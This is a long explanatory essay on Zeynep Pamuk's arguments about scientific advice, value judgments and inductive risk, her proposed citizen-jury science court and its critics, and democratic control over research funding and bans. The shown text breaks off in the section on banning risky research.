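# Zeynep Pamuk on expertise, risky science and democratic control of AI

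## Why Pamuk thinks scientific advice cannot be politically neutral

Zeynep Pamuk is a political theorist who studies the role of experts in democratic government. According to her Nuffield College staff page, *Zeynep Pamuk*, she earned a degree in ethics, politics and economics from Yale in 2011 and a doctorate in political science from Harvard in 2017. She held a fellowship at St John's College, Oxford, and taught at the University of California, San Diego, and the London School of Economics before returning to Oxford, where she is Associate Professor in Contemporary Political Theory. Princeton University Press published her first book, *Politics and Expertise: How to Use Science in a Democratic Society*, in 2021. It won the American Political Science Association's first-book award in political theory in 2022, according to the University of Oxford's page *Zeynep Pamuk*.

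The book opens in L'Aquila, an Italian town where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. Small tremors had shaken the town for three months, and residents wanted to know whether to leave. The civil protection agency called a short meeting of experts, one of whom said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but could not be ruled out. An official then told the press that the scientific community saw no danger. A court convicted seven people of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court later cleared six of them. Pamuk thinks the prosecution was the wrong response. She objects that officials used the authority of science to calm people who could have weighed the risk for themselves.

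In her book, Pamuk asks how a democracy should use knowledge that it needs but most of its citizens cannot check. She argues that the science governments receive is uncertain, incomplete and already shaped by scientists' own values, so citizens need some way to examine it before it settles policy. Writing for The Page 99 Test (2022), she names "the need for democratic scrutiny of the limits of science" as one of the book's main arguments. Her best-known proposal, a court in which ordinary citizens hear rival experts, is one way to provide that scrutiny.

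### The division of labour and Max Weber

Pamuk argues against the division-of-labour view, in which the public chooses the ends of policy and experts supply neutral facts about the means. The philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş points out in *The Democratization of Science* that this view assumes both that social and ethical values play no part when scientists judge whether a hypothesis is true, and that the public can work out what it wants without first learning from scientists what is possible or dangerous.

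Advisory bodies still describe their work as neutral. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, calls its work "policy-relevant, and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Pamuk quotes the phrase in her paper *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021). She also cites interviews by Michael Oppenheimer and his co-authors with scientists who had worked on assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and sea-level rise. Most of them thought it possible and necessary to inform policy while staying neutral. Organisers of the assessments had passed over scientists with public political views, even when those scientists were the most competent in the field.

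She traces the arrangement to the German sociologist Max Weber, who gave lectures on science and politics as vocations. For Weber, a scientist can tell you which means will achieve an end and what other effects they will have, but not whether the end is worth pursuing. The politician makes that choice and answers for the consequences. Eyal (2019), in *Trans-science as a vocation*, likewise reads the lecture on science as a blueprint for keeping discussion of means inside science and discussion of ends outside it.

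Pamuk rejects the scientific half of this bargain. In the abstract of her Harvard dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), she objects that the "Weberian division of labor" assumes an outdated picture of inquiry as value-free. In *Judging the Science*, his review of her book for Issues in Science and Technology, Alexander Stern reports that she extends this objection to Jürgen Habermas. Habermas attacked rule by experts, but she reads him as still treating science as purely technical within its own bounds.

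Pamuk keeps much of the political half of Weber's view. She writes in her book that scientists are "neither qualified nor properly authorized" to act as political representatives. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy*, she added that political leaders ought to do far more of the questioning themselves. This is close to Weber's view of who must answer for a decision. Weber also accepted, as Kurtulmuş notes, that values guide the choice of research topics. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the label "Weberian" suggests. It concerns what scientists do once they have a topic, and whether the choice of topic is as harmless to democracy as the division-of-labour view requires.

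### Where the values come in

*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* distinguishes objectivity, the empirical reliability of a claim, from neutrality, a stance advisers take. Neutral advisers refrain from moral and political judgments so that their advice can serve people of different outlooks evenhandedly. Pamuk does not doubt that findings can be reliable, but a reliable finding can still suit one group's purposes much better than another's. She is not accusing scientists of bias, and told Democracy Paradox that she avoids the word because it suggests prejudice.

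For Pamuk, politics enters scientific advice with the choice of what to study. Climate scientists know a great deal about global temperature but much less about what warming will do to a particular district, and the local models come mostly from Western countries. Pamuk observed in the podcast that a minister in an African state that expects some of the worst damage therefore has little information to work with. Researchers also gave far more attention to mitigation (cutting emissions) than to adaptation (coping with the warming that comes), without public debate about that priority. These choices matter even if the resulting science is correct, because the options scientists have studied look practical and the rest look like speculation.

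Advisers also make value judgments when they frame their findings. They use words such as "damage", "harm" or "risk", which Pamuk, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, calls "thick concepts" because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who reports that a disease has spread through a forest describes a change, calls it bad and suggests that the usual responses to disease are appropriate. Anyone who opposes treatment must then dispute the science or argue that treatment costs too much. Pamuk says an adviser could perhaps report only the chemistry and biology, but a bare list of changes in a lake would not tell a layperson whether the lake is safe, which is what people wanted to know.

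Leaving something out of a model can also be a political judgment. The modellers behind the advice on school closures during the pandemic had to decide what counted as health. If they ignored mental illness and children's later development, closing schools looked better than it otherwise would have. Pamuk says in the interview that such judgments usually enter models by omission, which makes them hard to contest. Critics have to notice that a variable is missing before they can dispute the choice to exclude it.

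Pamuk adds that the best-supported model is not always the best one to act on. A cruder disease model may cover the variables and timescales a government cares about, and a cautious government has reason to lean towards models that give more weight to bad outcomes. How much accuracy it should give up depends on how much it dislikes risk, which epidemiology cannot determine.

### How much evidence is enough

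The argument depends mostly on one further judgment, which is how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. No set of observations proves a general claim, so a scientist may be wrong to accept it or wrong not to. Philosophers call this inductive risk. C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner argued around 1950 that the amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how bad each error would be, and Heather Douglas revived this idea half a century later.

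An invented example shows how this works. A chemist tests a town's well and puts the probability that a solvent in it will make people ill at 10 per cent. The town can close the well or leave it open. Let C1 be the cost of acting needlessly (closing a safe well) and C2 the cost of failing to act (leaving a harmful one open), and let the right decision cost nothing in either case. If p is the probability of harm, closing the well has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving it open has an expected cost of p × C2. Closing is the better choice when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

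p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

A café owner in the town and a father of small children agree entirely about the chemistry, and both put C1 at 3. She puts C2 at 12, which makes her threshold 3/15, or 20 per cent, so at 10 per cent she wants the well open. He puts C2 at 57, which makes his threshold 3/60, or 5 per cent, so he wants it closed.

Suppose the council asks the chemist only whether the water is harmful, yes or no. If she follows the practice of journals in her field and requires strong evidence before asserting an effect, she will answer that the evidence is insufficient. The well will stay open, as the café owner wanted, without any debate. Kurtulmuş gives a similar example about a polluting factory and concludes that scientists who require such strong evidence exercise political power that is not rightfully theirs. Pamuk makes the same argument without the formula, which is ordinary decision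 theory.

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends a version of the view that the chemist should just report the 10 per cent and stop. He argues that scientists should state their uncertainty carefully and, where they must assert something, weaken the claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. This is a good answer in the case of the well. Pamuk objects that advisers who hedge in this way tend to leave out weakly supported possibilities, which may be exactly what the father cares about. Kurtulmuş raises another problem, taken from Justin Biddle and Rebecca Kukla. The chemist had to decide earlier which borderline cases to count as illness and which model to use, so the 10 per cent already depends on judgments of the same kind. These earlier choices surely matter more in some cases than in others. They may hardly change the figure in a field with long records, but they can change it a great deal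 for a new virus.

Whole disciplines differ in the standard of evidence they require. *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, an article by Levie based on an interview with Pamuk, describes an example from the book. Public-health epidemiologists accept many kinds of data and tolerate more false alarms because they want to intervene early, whereas clinical epidemiologists insist on randomised experiments because they worry more about misguided treatment. The same study can therefore be enough to justify a policy by one field's standards but not by the other's.

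### The paradox of scientific advice

Governments expect scientific committees to be both neutral and useful. Pamuk's paradox of scientific advice is that these demands conflict when the evidence is uncertain. Advisers who judge what matters and how much proof is enough give up the neutrality their authority depends on. If they decline to judge, they leave the government with little it can act on. "Paradox" is a strong word for this conflict, which she calls a trade-off in the paper's conclusion.

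A famous piece of pandemic modelling illustrates this. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, a figure often remembered as 500,000 for the United Kingdom. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. They also assumed no controls and no change in anyone's behaviour, which they called unlikely. Under these assumptions, 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus. If each early case infected 2.0 people instead, projected deaths fell to 410,000, and if each infected 2.6, they rose to 550,000. The best package of milder measures, meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it, would still leave around 250,000 people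 dead and push demand for intensive-care beds to at least eight times what hospitals could supply.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths was low in one respect, because it excluded any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals. But the team modelled only home isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities. They mentioned mass testing and contact tracing, which South Korea was already using, as something that would become more feasible once cases had fallen. Pamuk complained to Levie that the model took no account of depression, missed surgery or domestic violence. Levie adds that it counted deaths and ignored quality-adjusted life years, which weight lost years of life by a person's health.

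Ferguson and colleagues stated that they had not considered the ethics or economics of either strategy. But they concluded that suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That follows only if a quarter of a million deaths and swamped hospitals are intolerable, whatever harm suppression does. Most people would probably have agreed, but this is a judgment about what to tolerate, and the team made it without having measured that harm. Without such a judgment, they could have given ministers tables of results but no advice. They did write that the uncertainties were very large and that the social and economic effects would be profound. Levie's complaint that such matters stayed out of public debate before the lockdown therefore seems to apply more to ministers and journalists than to the modellers.

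Pamuk's paper cites the government modelling group's range of 250,000 to 500,000 deaths and does not discuss the Imperial model. It examines what the main advisory body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), did with that range. SAGE members later told reporters that they had not seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they thought the public would not accept one. The advisers were trying to be useful, but their private guess about politics kept that option out of their advice.

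American advisers did something similar with masks. In February and March 2020 nobody knew whether the virus spread through fine airborne droplets or whether people without symptoms could pass it on. Understating the value of masks would lead to more infections, while overstating it might lead the public to buy up supplies that health workers needed. Senior officials weighed these two errors themselves, decided against recommending masks and told the public flatly that masks did not work. In April they reversed the advice, and many people ignored the new message. Pamuk blames this more on the certainty of the first statement than on the reversal. She thinks people would have accepted the new advice more easily if they had heard about the disagreement in February.

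Douglas wants advisers to use the public's values when they make these value judgments. Pamuk agrees that this works where a society has already settled the trade-off, as it largely has for toxic air pollution, but with new science there is often no settled view to consult. Mark Brown would instead balance the perspectives on the committee. But a dozen experts will never resemble the population, and somebody must decide which perspectives are relevant before the committee has worked out what the issue is.

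Pamuk therefore wants advisers to publish majority and minority opinions, as US Supreme Court judges do, so that people outside the committee can see what the majority assumed and which alternative it rejected. Her best evidence is the American committee on immunisation practices, which meets in public. It first proposed vaccinating essential workers before older people, on grounds of racial justice, and called the resulting difference in deaths "minimal". Critics pointed out that the difference was thousands of lives, and the committee quickly moved people over 75 up the list. The episode shows that open reasoning can expose a bad value judgment in time to correct it. Pamuk says it cannot show how many lives her approach would have saved across the pandemic.

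### Climate science and the fear of helping deniers

Climate change is the hard case for this programme, and it also drew Pamuk to the subject. She told an interviewer, in a piece Social Science Space republished as *Science & Social Science*, that she had wondered why so much good climate scholarship was used so little in politics.

She accepts the consensus that the climate is warming and does not want anyone to reopen it. She asks scientists to say where firm knowledge ends, what they assumed, and which disagreements they failed to resolve. In climate science, that means being confident about global warming while admitting how little the models show about many particular places. It also means reporting some outcomes for which the evidence is thin. Oppenheimer and his co-authors found that assessment committees tend to settle on the minimum that all their members can accept. To someone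 planning a sea wall, a small chance of a very large rise in sea level may matter more than the agreed central estimate, for the same reason that the father in the invented town wanted the well closed at 10 per cent. She does not ask committees to release minutes or private discussions, because she thinks they argue more candidly behind closed doors.

Companies and politicians who want to delay action have long quoted scientists' doubts, and a published dissent would give them stronger material. This is Levie's main objection. He thinks the central problem is distrust of consensus where consensus exists, and that Pamuk's reforms could lend legitimacy to extreme views. Kurtulmuş describes a precedent in which tobacco companies selectively produced and shared research to create uncertainty about smoking. Such selection can mislead the public even when each researcher behaves impeccably.

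Pamuk offers several replies to this objection, some stronger than others. She cites experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and co-authors as evidence that people do not lose trust in a finding when scientists report its uncertainty, especially in numbers. That helps against the idea that the public cannot bear doubt, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an industry spends money to spread one dissenting opinion. She also argues that the objection assumes the worst of politicians and the best of scientists. In 1976 American advisers unanimously backed mass vaccination against swine flu after the director of the Centers for Disease Control had polled them by telephone, although several privately thought a pandemic unlikely. The government vaccinated 40 million people, the pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. Trust in vaccination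 suffered badly. False unanimity can therefore do harm too, though we cannot tell from this case whether it usually does more harm than open disagreement. Pamuk concedes that she cannot fully refute the objection without evidence on how politicians behave under different arrangements, and little such evidence exists because committees rarely publish dissents.

Her more interesting reply is about why denial finds an audience. She told Levie that people believe newspaper columnists who doubt climate science over the scientific institutions because the columnists speak to readers' fears and values, while the institutions present a finished policy as "the facts". Some apparent denial may also be a disagreement about how much a risk matters. A parent who refuses a vaccine may understand that serious reactions are very rare, but give so much weight to injuring the child that even a tiny probability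 decides the matter. Pamuk regards the refusal as a failure of solidarity, but if she has the cause right, repeating the safety data will not change the parent's mind. This explanation fits vaccines better than climate change, where many people deny the warming itself. Cole (2023), in his review *Zeynep Pamuk*, makes the related criticism that the book as a whole rarely discusses which economic interests gain from the way science and politics interact.

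Pamuk also does not accept that uncertainty is a reason for governments to do less. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argued that experts know too little to govern well, and that people should rely more on their freedom to leave arrangements that fail them. Pamuk replies in *What Follows from the Problem of Ignorance?* (2021) that his scepticism is just as compatible with radical collective action.

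She therefore needs a way to tell honest doubt from bad faith. In her essay "The People vs. the Experts", part of a symposium by Moore, Invernizzi-Accetti and colleagues (2020), *Beyond Populism and Technocracy*, she argues that sceptics keep debating the evidence, as AIDS activists did when they fought medical researchers over the design of drug trials, while deniers refuse to engage. The two can look the same on paper, since either can quote a minority report. They are easier to tell apart when someone has to defend a claim in public against an opponent who knows the field, and Stern quotes her warning that without "respectable public platforms" for exposing bad-faith claims, even more people may believe them.

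## How her science court would work, and the objections to it

Pamuk found a model for this kind of public confrontation in a proposal by Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory. In 1967 he published a plan for what journalists later nicknamed the science court. He complained that experts made contradictory technical claims in public without having to answer one another.

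### Kantrowitz's court of scientists

Physics Today's *Advisory group recommends test of science court* (1976) set out his procedure. A government body that had to choose between conflicting scientific arguments would request a hearing and pay for it. Advocates for each side would agree on the wording of the question and appoint judges, who would be scientists from outside the disputed field. Judges and advocates would then identify which factual claims the two sides disagreed on. After testimony and cross-examination, the judges would report what they took the facts to be, without recommending policy. A court on nuclear safety, for example, could estimate the chance of an accident but not say whether the electricity was worth the risk.

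The plan had powerful supporters. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force that President Gerald Ford's administration set up to explore it, recounts its history in *The Science Court* (1993). About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the idea at Leesburg, Virginia, in 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977, the leaders of 28 scientific societies had endorsed one too. Within days, Jimmy Carter replaced Ford. His administration had other priorities, and the plan faded.

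Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. Two utilities wanted to run a 172-mile high-voltage line across farmland, and in March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine the line's risks to health and safety. The utilities liked that scope. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed and where else it could go, and they wanted the governor himself as judge. Perpich turned them down and the court never sat, according to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978). The political scientist Maria Hedlund writes in her Swedish review *Politics and Expertise* that the farmers saw the separation of facts from politics as a cover for handing a political decision to technical experts. They asked for money to bring in their own experts. Pamuk's court would give the farmers much of what they wanted.

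Mazur draws a different lesson. He and Kantrowitz went on to run small trials in universities, on subjects such as missile defence and the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State. At Syracuse University, Mazur passed lists of factual claims between scientists who disagreed about the fields around power lines. These scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their differences directly. One round of revision was enough to isolate the disputed facts. Mazur calls the philosophical objection "a red herring" and says that none of the trials had serious trouble separating facts from policy.

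This is the best evidence against Pamuk's main change to the plan, but the same trials also partly support her. Nobody could settle any of the claims still in dispute at the end, usually for lack of data. Judges could only have reported that the answers were unknown, so Mazur decided that the court did not need judges. A government would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to go ahead with the line, and Pamuk gives that question to citizens.

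### Pamuk's version, from petition to recommendation

Pamuk keeps Kantrowitz's rival advocates and their cross-examination, but replaces the judges with a citizen jury, a small group of ordinary people chosen at random. Her court would also recommend a policy instead of ruling on facts. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she gives the example of choosing between strict lockdowns and a looser Covid-19 policy.

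Kantrowitz left the decision to call a hearing to government, whereas Pamuk would let citizens start one by collecting a set number of signatures. She told Levie that citizens need this power over the agenda because experts otherwise have too much say in how the debate is framed. For example, parents and shopkeepers who find a lockdown too strict could gather the signatures.

The question before the court should concern a policy with a large scientific component and preferably have a yes-or-no answer. Mikołaj Szafrański, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, cites her example of whether a government should order a nationwide lockdown against Covid-19. Kantrowitz's judges could have considered only a factual part of this question, such as how many infections school closures prevent. Pamuk thinks a separate hearing on the facts would hide the choices behind them, including which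 harms the modellers counted.

Each side would then recruit its own scientists. As Stern explains, the petitioners would have some public money and probably some help from interest groups, and the court's government-paid staff would argue the opposite side. In the Covid case, the petitioners might call an epidemiologist and a child psychologist, and the staff might call modellers who favoured the lockdown. Mazur found in every trial that the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded into taking part. Pamuk's court solves this problem because its staff can make the winning side's case if that side stays away.

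The experts defend their positions and take questions from each other and from the jurors. The dispute over the Great Barrington Declaration suggests what this questioning might reveal. Three scientists issued the declaration in 2020, proposing to shield vulnerable people while everyone else built up immunity through infection. In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, Pamuk criticises them for giving no proof of the harms they blamed on lockdowns and for presenting a moral view about whose needs come first as if it were science. In a science court, an opposing expert could have asked for that proof, and asked how anyone would shield a grandmother who lives with her grandchildren. The petitioners' experts could have asked why the models left out depression and lost schooling. Pamuk leaves most of the questioning to the experts because, as Hedlund reports, only another expert is likely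 to notice that a scientist has withheld information or picked the convenient studies.

The jurors then deliberate among themselves. Pamuk wants them to judge the experts rather than debate with them, because laypeople are at a disadvantage when they argue directly with scientists. The jurors do not have to decide which model is true. They might accept that looser rules would lead to more deaths and still prefer them for the children's sake, or they might find the shielding plan too poorly supported to risk. Szafrański lists three reasons she gives for using a jury: it expresses popular sovereignty, it brings in local knowledge and community values, and it lets ordinary people see how the institution works. She also thought a court made up only of scientists was elitist.

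Finally, the jury recommends one of the two policies. Kantrowitz's court was also advisory, but Pamuk keeps hers advisory on democratic grounds, because the jurors are unelected and a binding verdict would exclude everyone else from the decision. She told Democracy Paradox that the rules might oblige officials to consider the recommendation and to hold another court if they rejected it. Under such a rule, if the jury favoured looser restrictions, ministers could keep the lockdown but would have to hold a second court. Citizens could also reopen the question if the evidence changed, for instance when a vaccine arrived.

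Covid is partly an awkward example because the court would have been too slow for Britain's first lockdown. The government imposed that lockdown a week after the Imperial College projections appeared, which was too little time to collect signatures, recruit experts and hold a hearing. The court seems better suited to later decisions, such as how long to keep schools closed.

### Can a jury do the job?

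Stern points out that many jurors would arrive with preconceptions, whereas a legal jury is ideally free of bias. Pamuk expects jurors to bring their political beliefs. This is a reasonable answer, since the question before a science court is partly about values. For example, a court on lockdowns ought to hear the concerns of a juror who worries about her children's schooling.

It matters more whether the mix of jurors resembles the public, and a small random group may not. Suppose that parents of school-age children make up a fifth of a country's adults. The chance that a jury of 12 contains none of them is about 7 per cent (0.8^12), and for a jury of 24 it is about 0.5 per cent. Pamuk objects that balanced expert committees are too small to resemble the population, and this objection also applies to juries of this size. Organisers could use larger juries, or select jurors so that their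 ages and incomes match the country's.

That would not help at the petition stage, where people with money and organisation can gather signatures most easily. Cole complains that Pamuk never says how to stop public input from favouring the affluent and educated.

To show that jurors are competent, Pamuk cites Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of American jury trials in the 1950s and 1960s, which found that in most cases the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury. Szafrański doubts that this carries over to a science court, arguing that courts selected juries differently then and that those trials concerned individuals rather than policies that divide a country. A further problem is that agreement with a judge is some evidence that a jury has assessed guilt correctly, but there is no comparable benchmark for the right lockdown policy. The study therefore supports the claim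 that laypeople can follow testimony, but it is much weaker evidence that they would choose policies well. Pamuk told Undark that a science court would need a more scientifically literate public, though jurors would not need doctorates.

Hedlund asks how citizens can agree when they differ over what counts as convincing evidence. They may not agree, but a majority vote would still produce a recommendation, and the outvoted jurors could publish their reasons, as Pamuk wants dissenting scientists to do.

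### Who controls the hearing, and who has to listen?

Legislators could ignore the result, as Stern notes. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to send all the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate to the legislature, but he broke the promise, and many of the proposals came to nothing. Pamuk told Levie that the convention still had a lot of impact, because its proposals went further than politics seemed to be heading. She conceded that politicians should have to commit more seriously to such bodies, "so it's not window dressing". Her rule about a second hearing would help, but a government could abuse it by calling one jury after another until it got the answer it wanted. A duty to publish detailed reasons for rejecting a result might work better.

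The two-sided format raises a different problem, because many policy questions have more than two answers. One of Pamuk's own examples is a choice between climate policies A, B and C. A jury asked to choose between a strict and a loose lockdown might never have heard about South Korea's alternative of mass testing and contact tracing. The court could admit a third or fourth side, but this would make the hearing longer and more confusing.

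Having one scientist speak for each position can also make a fringe view look respectable, because jurors may suppose that the profession is evenly split when it is not. This is a version of Levie's worry about lending legitimacy to extreme views. Pamuk replies that open argument also lets people see what scientists agree on. She told Undark that people who watched scientists argue about Covid policy would notice that none of them was calling vaccines ineffective. But a few scientists will defend almost any claim, so this works only if someone keeps them out or tells the jury how few of their colleagues agree with them. Stern says her procedures would not give every crank a hearing, though an unreasonable view with a wide following might get one so that experts could refute it in public.

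Somebody must then decide who counts as a crank. Letting each side choose its experts removes the need for a single panel that everyone trusts, but the court's staff would still have a lot of power. They would argue one side of every case, and Stern expects people to accuse them of bias in setting the procedures as well. It would surely be better to have a separate office admit experts. Stern also fears that the most extreme and engaged groups could turn the court into "yet another venue for dissembling and spin".

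Experts may also be reluctant to argue against one another. In 1977 the US Department of Energy used a similar procedure to assess 11 designs for fusion reactors, with advocates to defend each design and critics to look for its weaknesses. Physics Today reported that James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised it, was generally pleased but complained that some critics did not take the job seriously enough. Other critics came to support a design once its advocates had produced convincing evidence. Scientists ought to change their minds in response to evidence, and a jury might learn more from seeing them do so than from seeing them refuse. But Pamuk therefore cannot count on sustained disagreement between experts to expose every weakness.

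Szafrański's deepest objection is that a court cannot settle an intense political conflict. He borrows the lawyer Jacques Vergès's phrase "a trial of rupture" for a trial that turns into a challenge to the state behind it. People who regard a lockdown as an abuse of power may see a state-funded court as more of the same. The Minnesota farmers felt similarly. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed them and concluded that they objected mainly to giving up their land, without their consent, for a social need they doubted existed, rather than to the risks to health and safety. Pamuk's court would at least hear that complaint, which Kantrowitz's would have excluded. But a farmer who lost the case would still lose the land, and might be no more willing to accept it.

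Pamuk told Democracy Paradox that the court's verdict is "for here and now", although she hopes it could calm a dispute enough for officials to handle later evidence without a fight. Craig (2014), in *Citizen Forums Against Technocracy?*, is more pessimistic about such institutions. He thinks citizen forums on science are unpromising beyond the local level and may even make technocracy worse.

### Trials with citizen juries

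The University of Minnesota has run a course called Science Court since 2018, under Ellad Tadmor, a professor of aerospace engineering. Students choose a controversial question and study it for a semester. According to the university's *Science Court Mission*, a science team checks one common set of facts, a legal team uses those facts to argue both sides before a citizen jury, and a media team reports on the case. Topics have included federal investment in nuclear power and compulsory civil service.

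Like Pamuk's court, the course puts two sides of a policy question to laypeople, but its jurors are local volunteers, its advocates are students and the verdict has no consequences. A bigger difference is that the course uses an agreed set of facts, whereas Pamuk wants jurors to see experts fight over the facts. In *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* (2024), Arik Shams, Leana King and Joy Liu give no figures on how the course affected its jurors, but they did speak to one from the 2019 trial on nuclear power, who trusted the information because he saw the students as impartial. We can infer little from this about whether Pamuk's jurors would trust what they heard, because they would be listening to experts whom the two sides had picked.

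A more realistic trial took place in Britain in 2022, when Wellcome Connecting Science, a genomics programme, asked a citizens' jury whether the government should allow scientists to edit the DNA of human embryos to treat serious genetic conditions. The jurors, who included people directly affected by genetic conditions, spent four days listening to experts and deliberating. Shams, King and Liu describe the jury's report as detailed and nuanced. This shows that laypeople can produce a considered answer to a hard scientific and moral question, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the hearings improved it.

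This was still quite different from Pamuk's design. The organisers chose people with a stake in the subject, while she would draw names at random, and the experts gave presentations instead of arguing rival cases. She suspects that such forums leave experts too much control. The sociologist Anders Blok, who was studying Denmark's citizens' assembly on climate when he reviewed her book in *Politics and Expertise* (2023), found both that criticism and her alternative persuasive. The British jurors could set out the conditions under which they would allow embryo editing, which they could not have done in a yes-or-no verdict. A jury on lockdowns might also want to set conditions, for example by accepting closed shops only if the schools stayed open.

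## Who should decide which research is funded and which is forbidden

A jury in a science court can only choose among options that somebody has already studied. If nobody has paid for research on adapting to a hotter climate, no expert can offer the jurors a well-tested plan. Pamuk therefore wants citizens to have a say much earlier, when governments decide which research to fund and, in rare cases, which to stop.

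### Why scientists control the money

The usual case for leaving funding to scientists goes back to Vannevar Bush, an engineer whom President Franklin Roosevelt asked to plan postwar American science. In 1945 Bush argued that if the government paid and scientists followed their curiosity, the public would get jobs, higher wages, cures and better defence. In *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, Pamuk (2018) objects that he had no evidence for this, because no country had funded basic research on such a scale before.

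Michael Polanyi, a scientist who became a philosopher, argued that nobody can predict where the next big discovery will come from, so a committee that steers science towards a social goal will fail. He also compared science to a jigsaw puzzle. Only the scientists working beside a gap can tell which piece might fit it, he said, so they should decide where the money goes.

Pamuk accepts that discoveries are unpredictable, but points out that this would equally justify dividing the money evenly or by lottery. Polanyi's conclusion therefore depends on his jigsaw analogy, which she challenges using the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of methods and assumptions, and resist ideas that threaten it until the paradigm breaks down. His examples of people who overturned a paradigm, such as Copernicus and Lavoisier,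 did not need a grant from a committee of its defenders, but modern researchers usually do, and the committee can turn them down.

The philosopher John Rawls grouped science with opera as something a state may fund if enough citizens want it. Pamuk thinks science is different because governments treat its findings as the authority on what is true. Science helps governments find policies that work and gives citizens knowledge to check what officials tell them, and both are reasons to protect scientists from interference. But research also shapes the political agenda, which is a reason for public control.

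Pamuk's compromise is for elected representatives to set priorities between fields, such as medicine and oceanography, while scientists go on judging proposals within each field. Public authorities would make sure that unorthodox work had a chance, much as antitrust law protects small firms from monopolies. They might reserve committee seats for outsiders, or hold a lottery among proposals that pass a basic test of quality. No politician or professor would pick the winner of a lottery, but experts would still run the quality test and could reject a radical proposal before the draw. In her book, Pamuk also asks for a large survey of what publicly funded research has achieved over the decades, since voters can hardly set priorities without knowing this.

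### When an elected government cuts research

Anyone who wants more politics in science funding has to explain what is wrong when politicians use their power over it badly. The second Trump administration has made this question urgent. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reported in June 2026 that the status of perhaps 2,600 federal grants, worth about $1.4 billion, was still unresolved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which used to issue up to 850 calls a year for specific kinds of research, issued 120 in 2025 and 14 by mid-March 2026.

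American agencies have generally funded proposals in order of their reviewers' scores until the money ran out, as Persuasion's *Trump's Threat to Scientific Research* explains. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule to change this. Reviewers would still advise, but political appointees would personally approve every discretionary grant, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Foreclosing on the future*.

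In *How to Save Science*, a 2026 essay for Boston Review, Pamuk calls science "the precondition of democratic government in modern societies" because citizens need it to deliberate and to hold policymakers to account. She thinks people who defend research only for its cures and economic growth overlook this. She also wants citizens to have more say over research, but argues that the proposed rule would merely replace the unaccountable judgment of scientific elites with that of presidential appointees, who could end a project "for convenience" whenever priorities shifted.

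This is slightly hasty, because appointees answer to an elected president and peer reviewers do not. The law professor Bagenstos (2026) makes a better argument in *The unitary executive assault*, his reply to her essay. Voters also elect Congress, which had repeatedly required research on subjects the administration then refused to fund. He argues that such laws have more democratic authority than one president's decision, since a vote for a president is not a vote for all of his views on science. Congress also required peer review at the NIH, so scientists who score grants there are using power that elected politicians gave them.

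But if Congress itself voted to end climate research after an election fought on the issue, Bagenstos's argument would give the research little protection, because he thinks democratic bodies must be able to take back any power they delegate. Pamuk's argument would give more, because the cut would deprive citizens of what they need to judge the government's climate policy, so the majority would be weakening a check on itself. She also argues that a state with a duty to help victims of climate disasters may have a duty to fund the research this requires. But she concedes that there may be no persuasive argument for continued funding when most people regard the research as harmful or biased.

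Her point about accountability seems to justify a stricter rule than that. A majority may prefer oceanography to space travel, but it should not stop scientists from measuring something because the results embarrass its leaders. The difficulty is that a government suppressing a finding will call it a change of priorities. Bagenstos credits Pamuk with suggesting citizen oversight juries, which could at least make officials explain such a change in public.

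### The slippery slope from research to use

A ban restricts a scientist more than losing a grant does, because it also rules out looking for money elsewhere. In *Risk and Fear*, Pamuk (2021) asks when a democracy may ban research. She is concerned with technologies that promise large benefits but could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Nobody can fully list their possible outcomes, and people could not escape their effects by declining to use them. One of her main examples is stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of sulphate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might slow global warming, but it might also damage the ozone layer and disrupt monsoons, and stopping suddenly could cause rapid warming.

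People who want to stop such research usually give a slippery-slope argument:

1. Research on the technology will lead to its use.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against using it.
3. Therefore nobody should research it.

The first premise is a forecast about what governments will do, perhaps decades from now. The second depends partly on unknown facts, such as how spraying would affect rainfall in India. It also involves normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is right or valuable. For instance, people may disagree about whether it is acceptable to cool the planet if doing so causes drought in one region. Opponents of the research therefore cannot prove their conclusion. Supporters cannot disprove it either, because a lack of evidence of harm does not establish safety, and the research that might settle the matter is itself in dispute.

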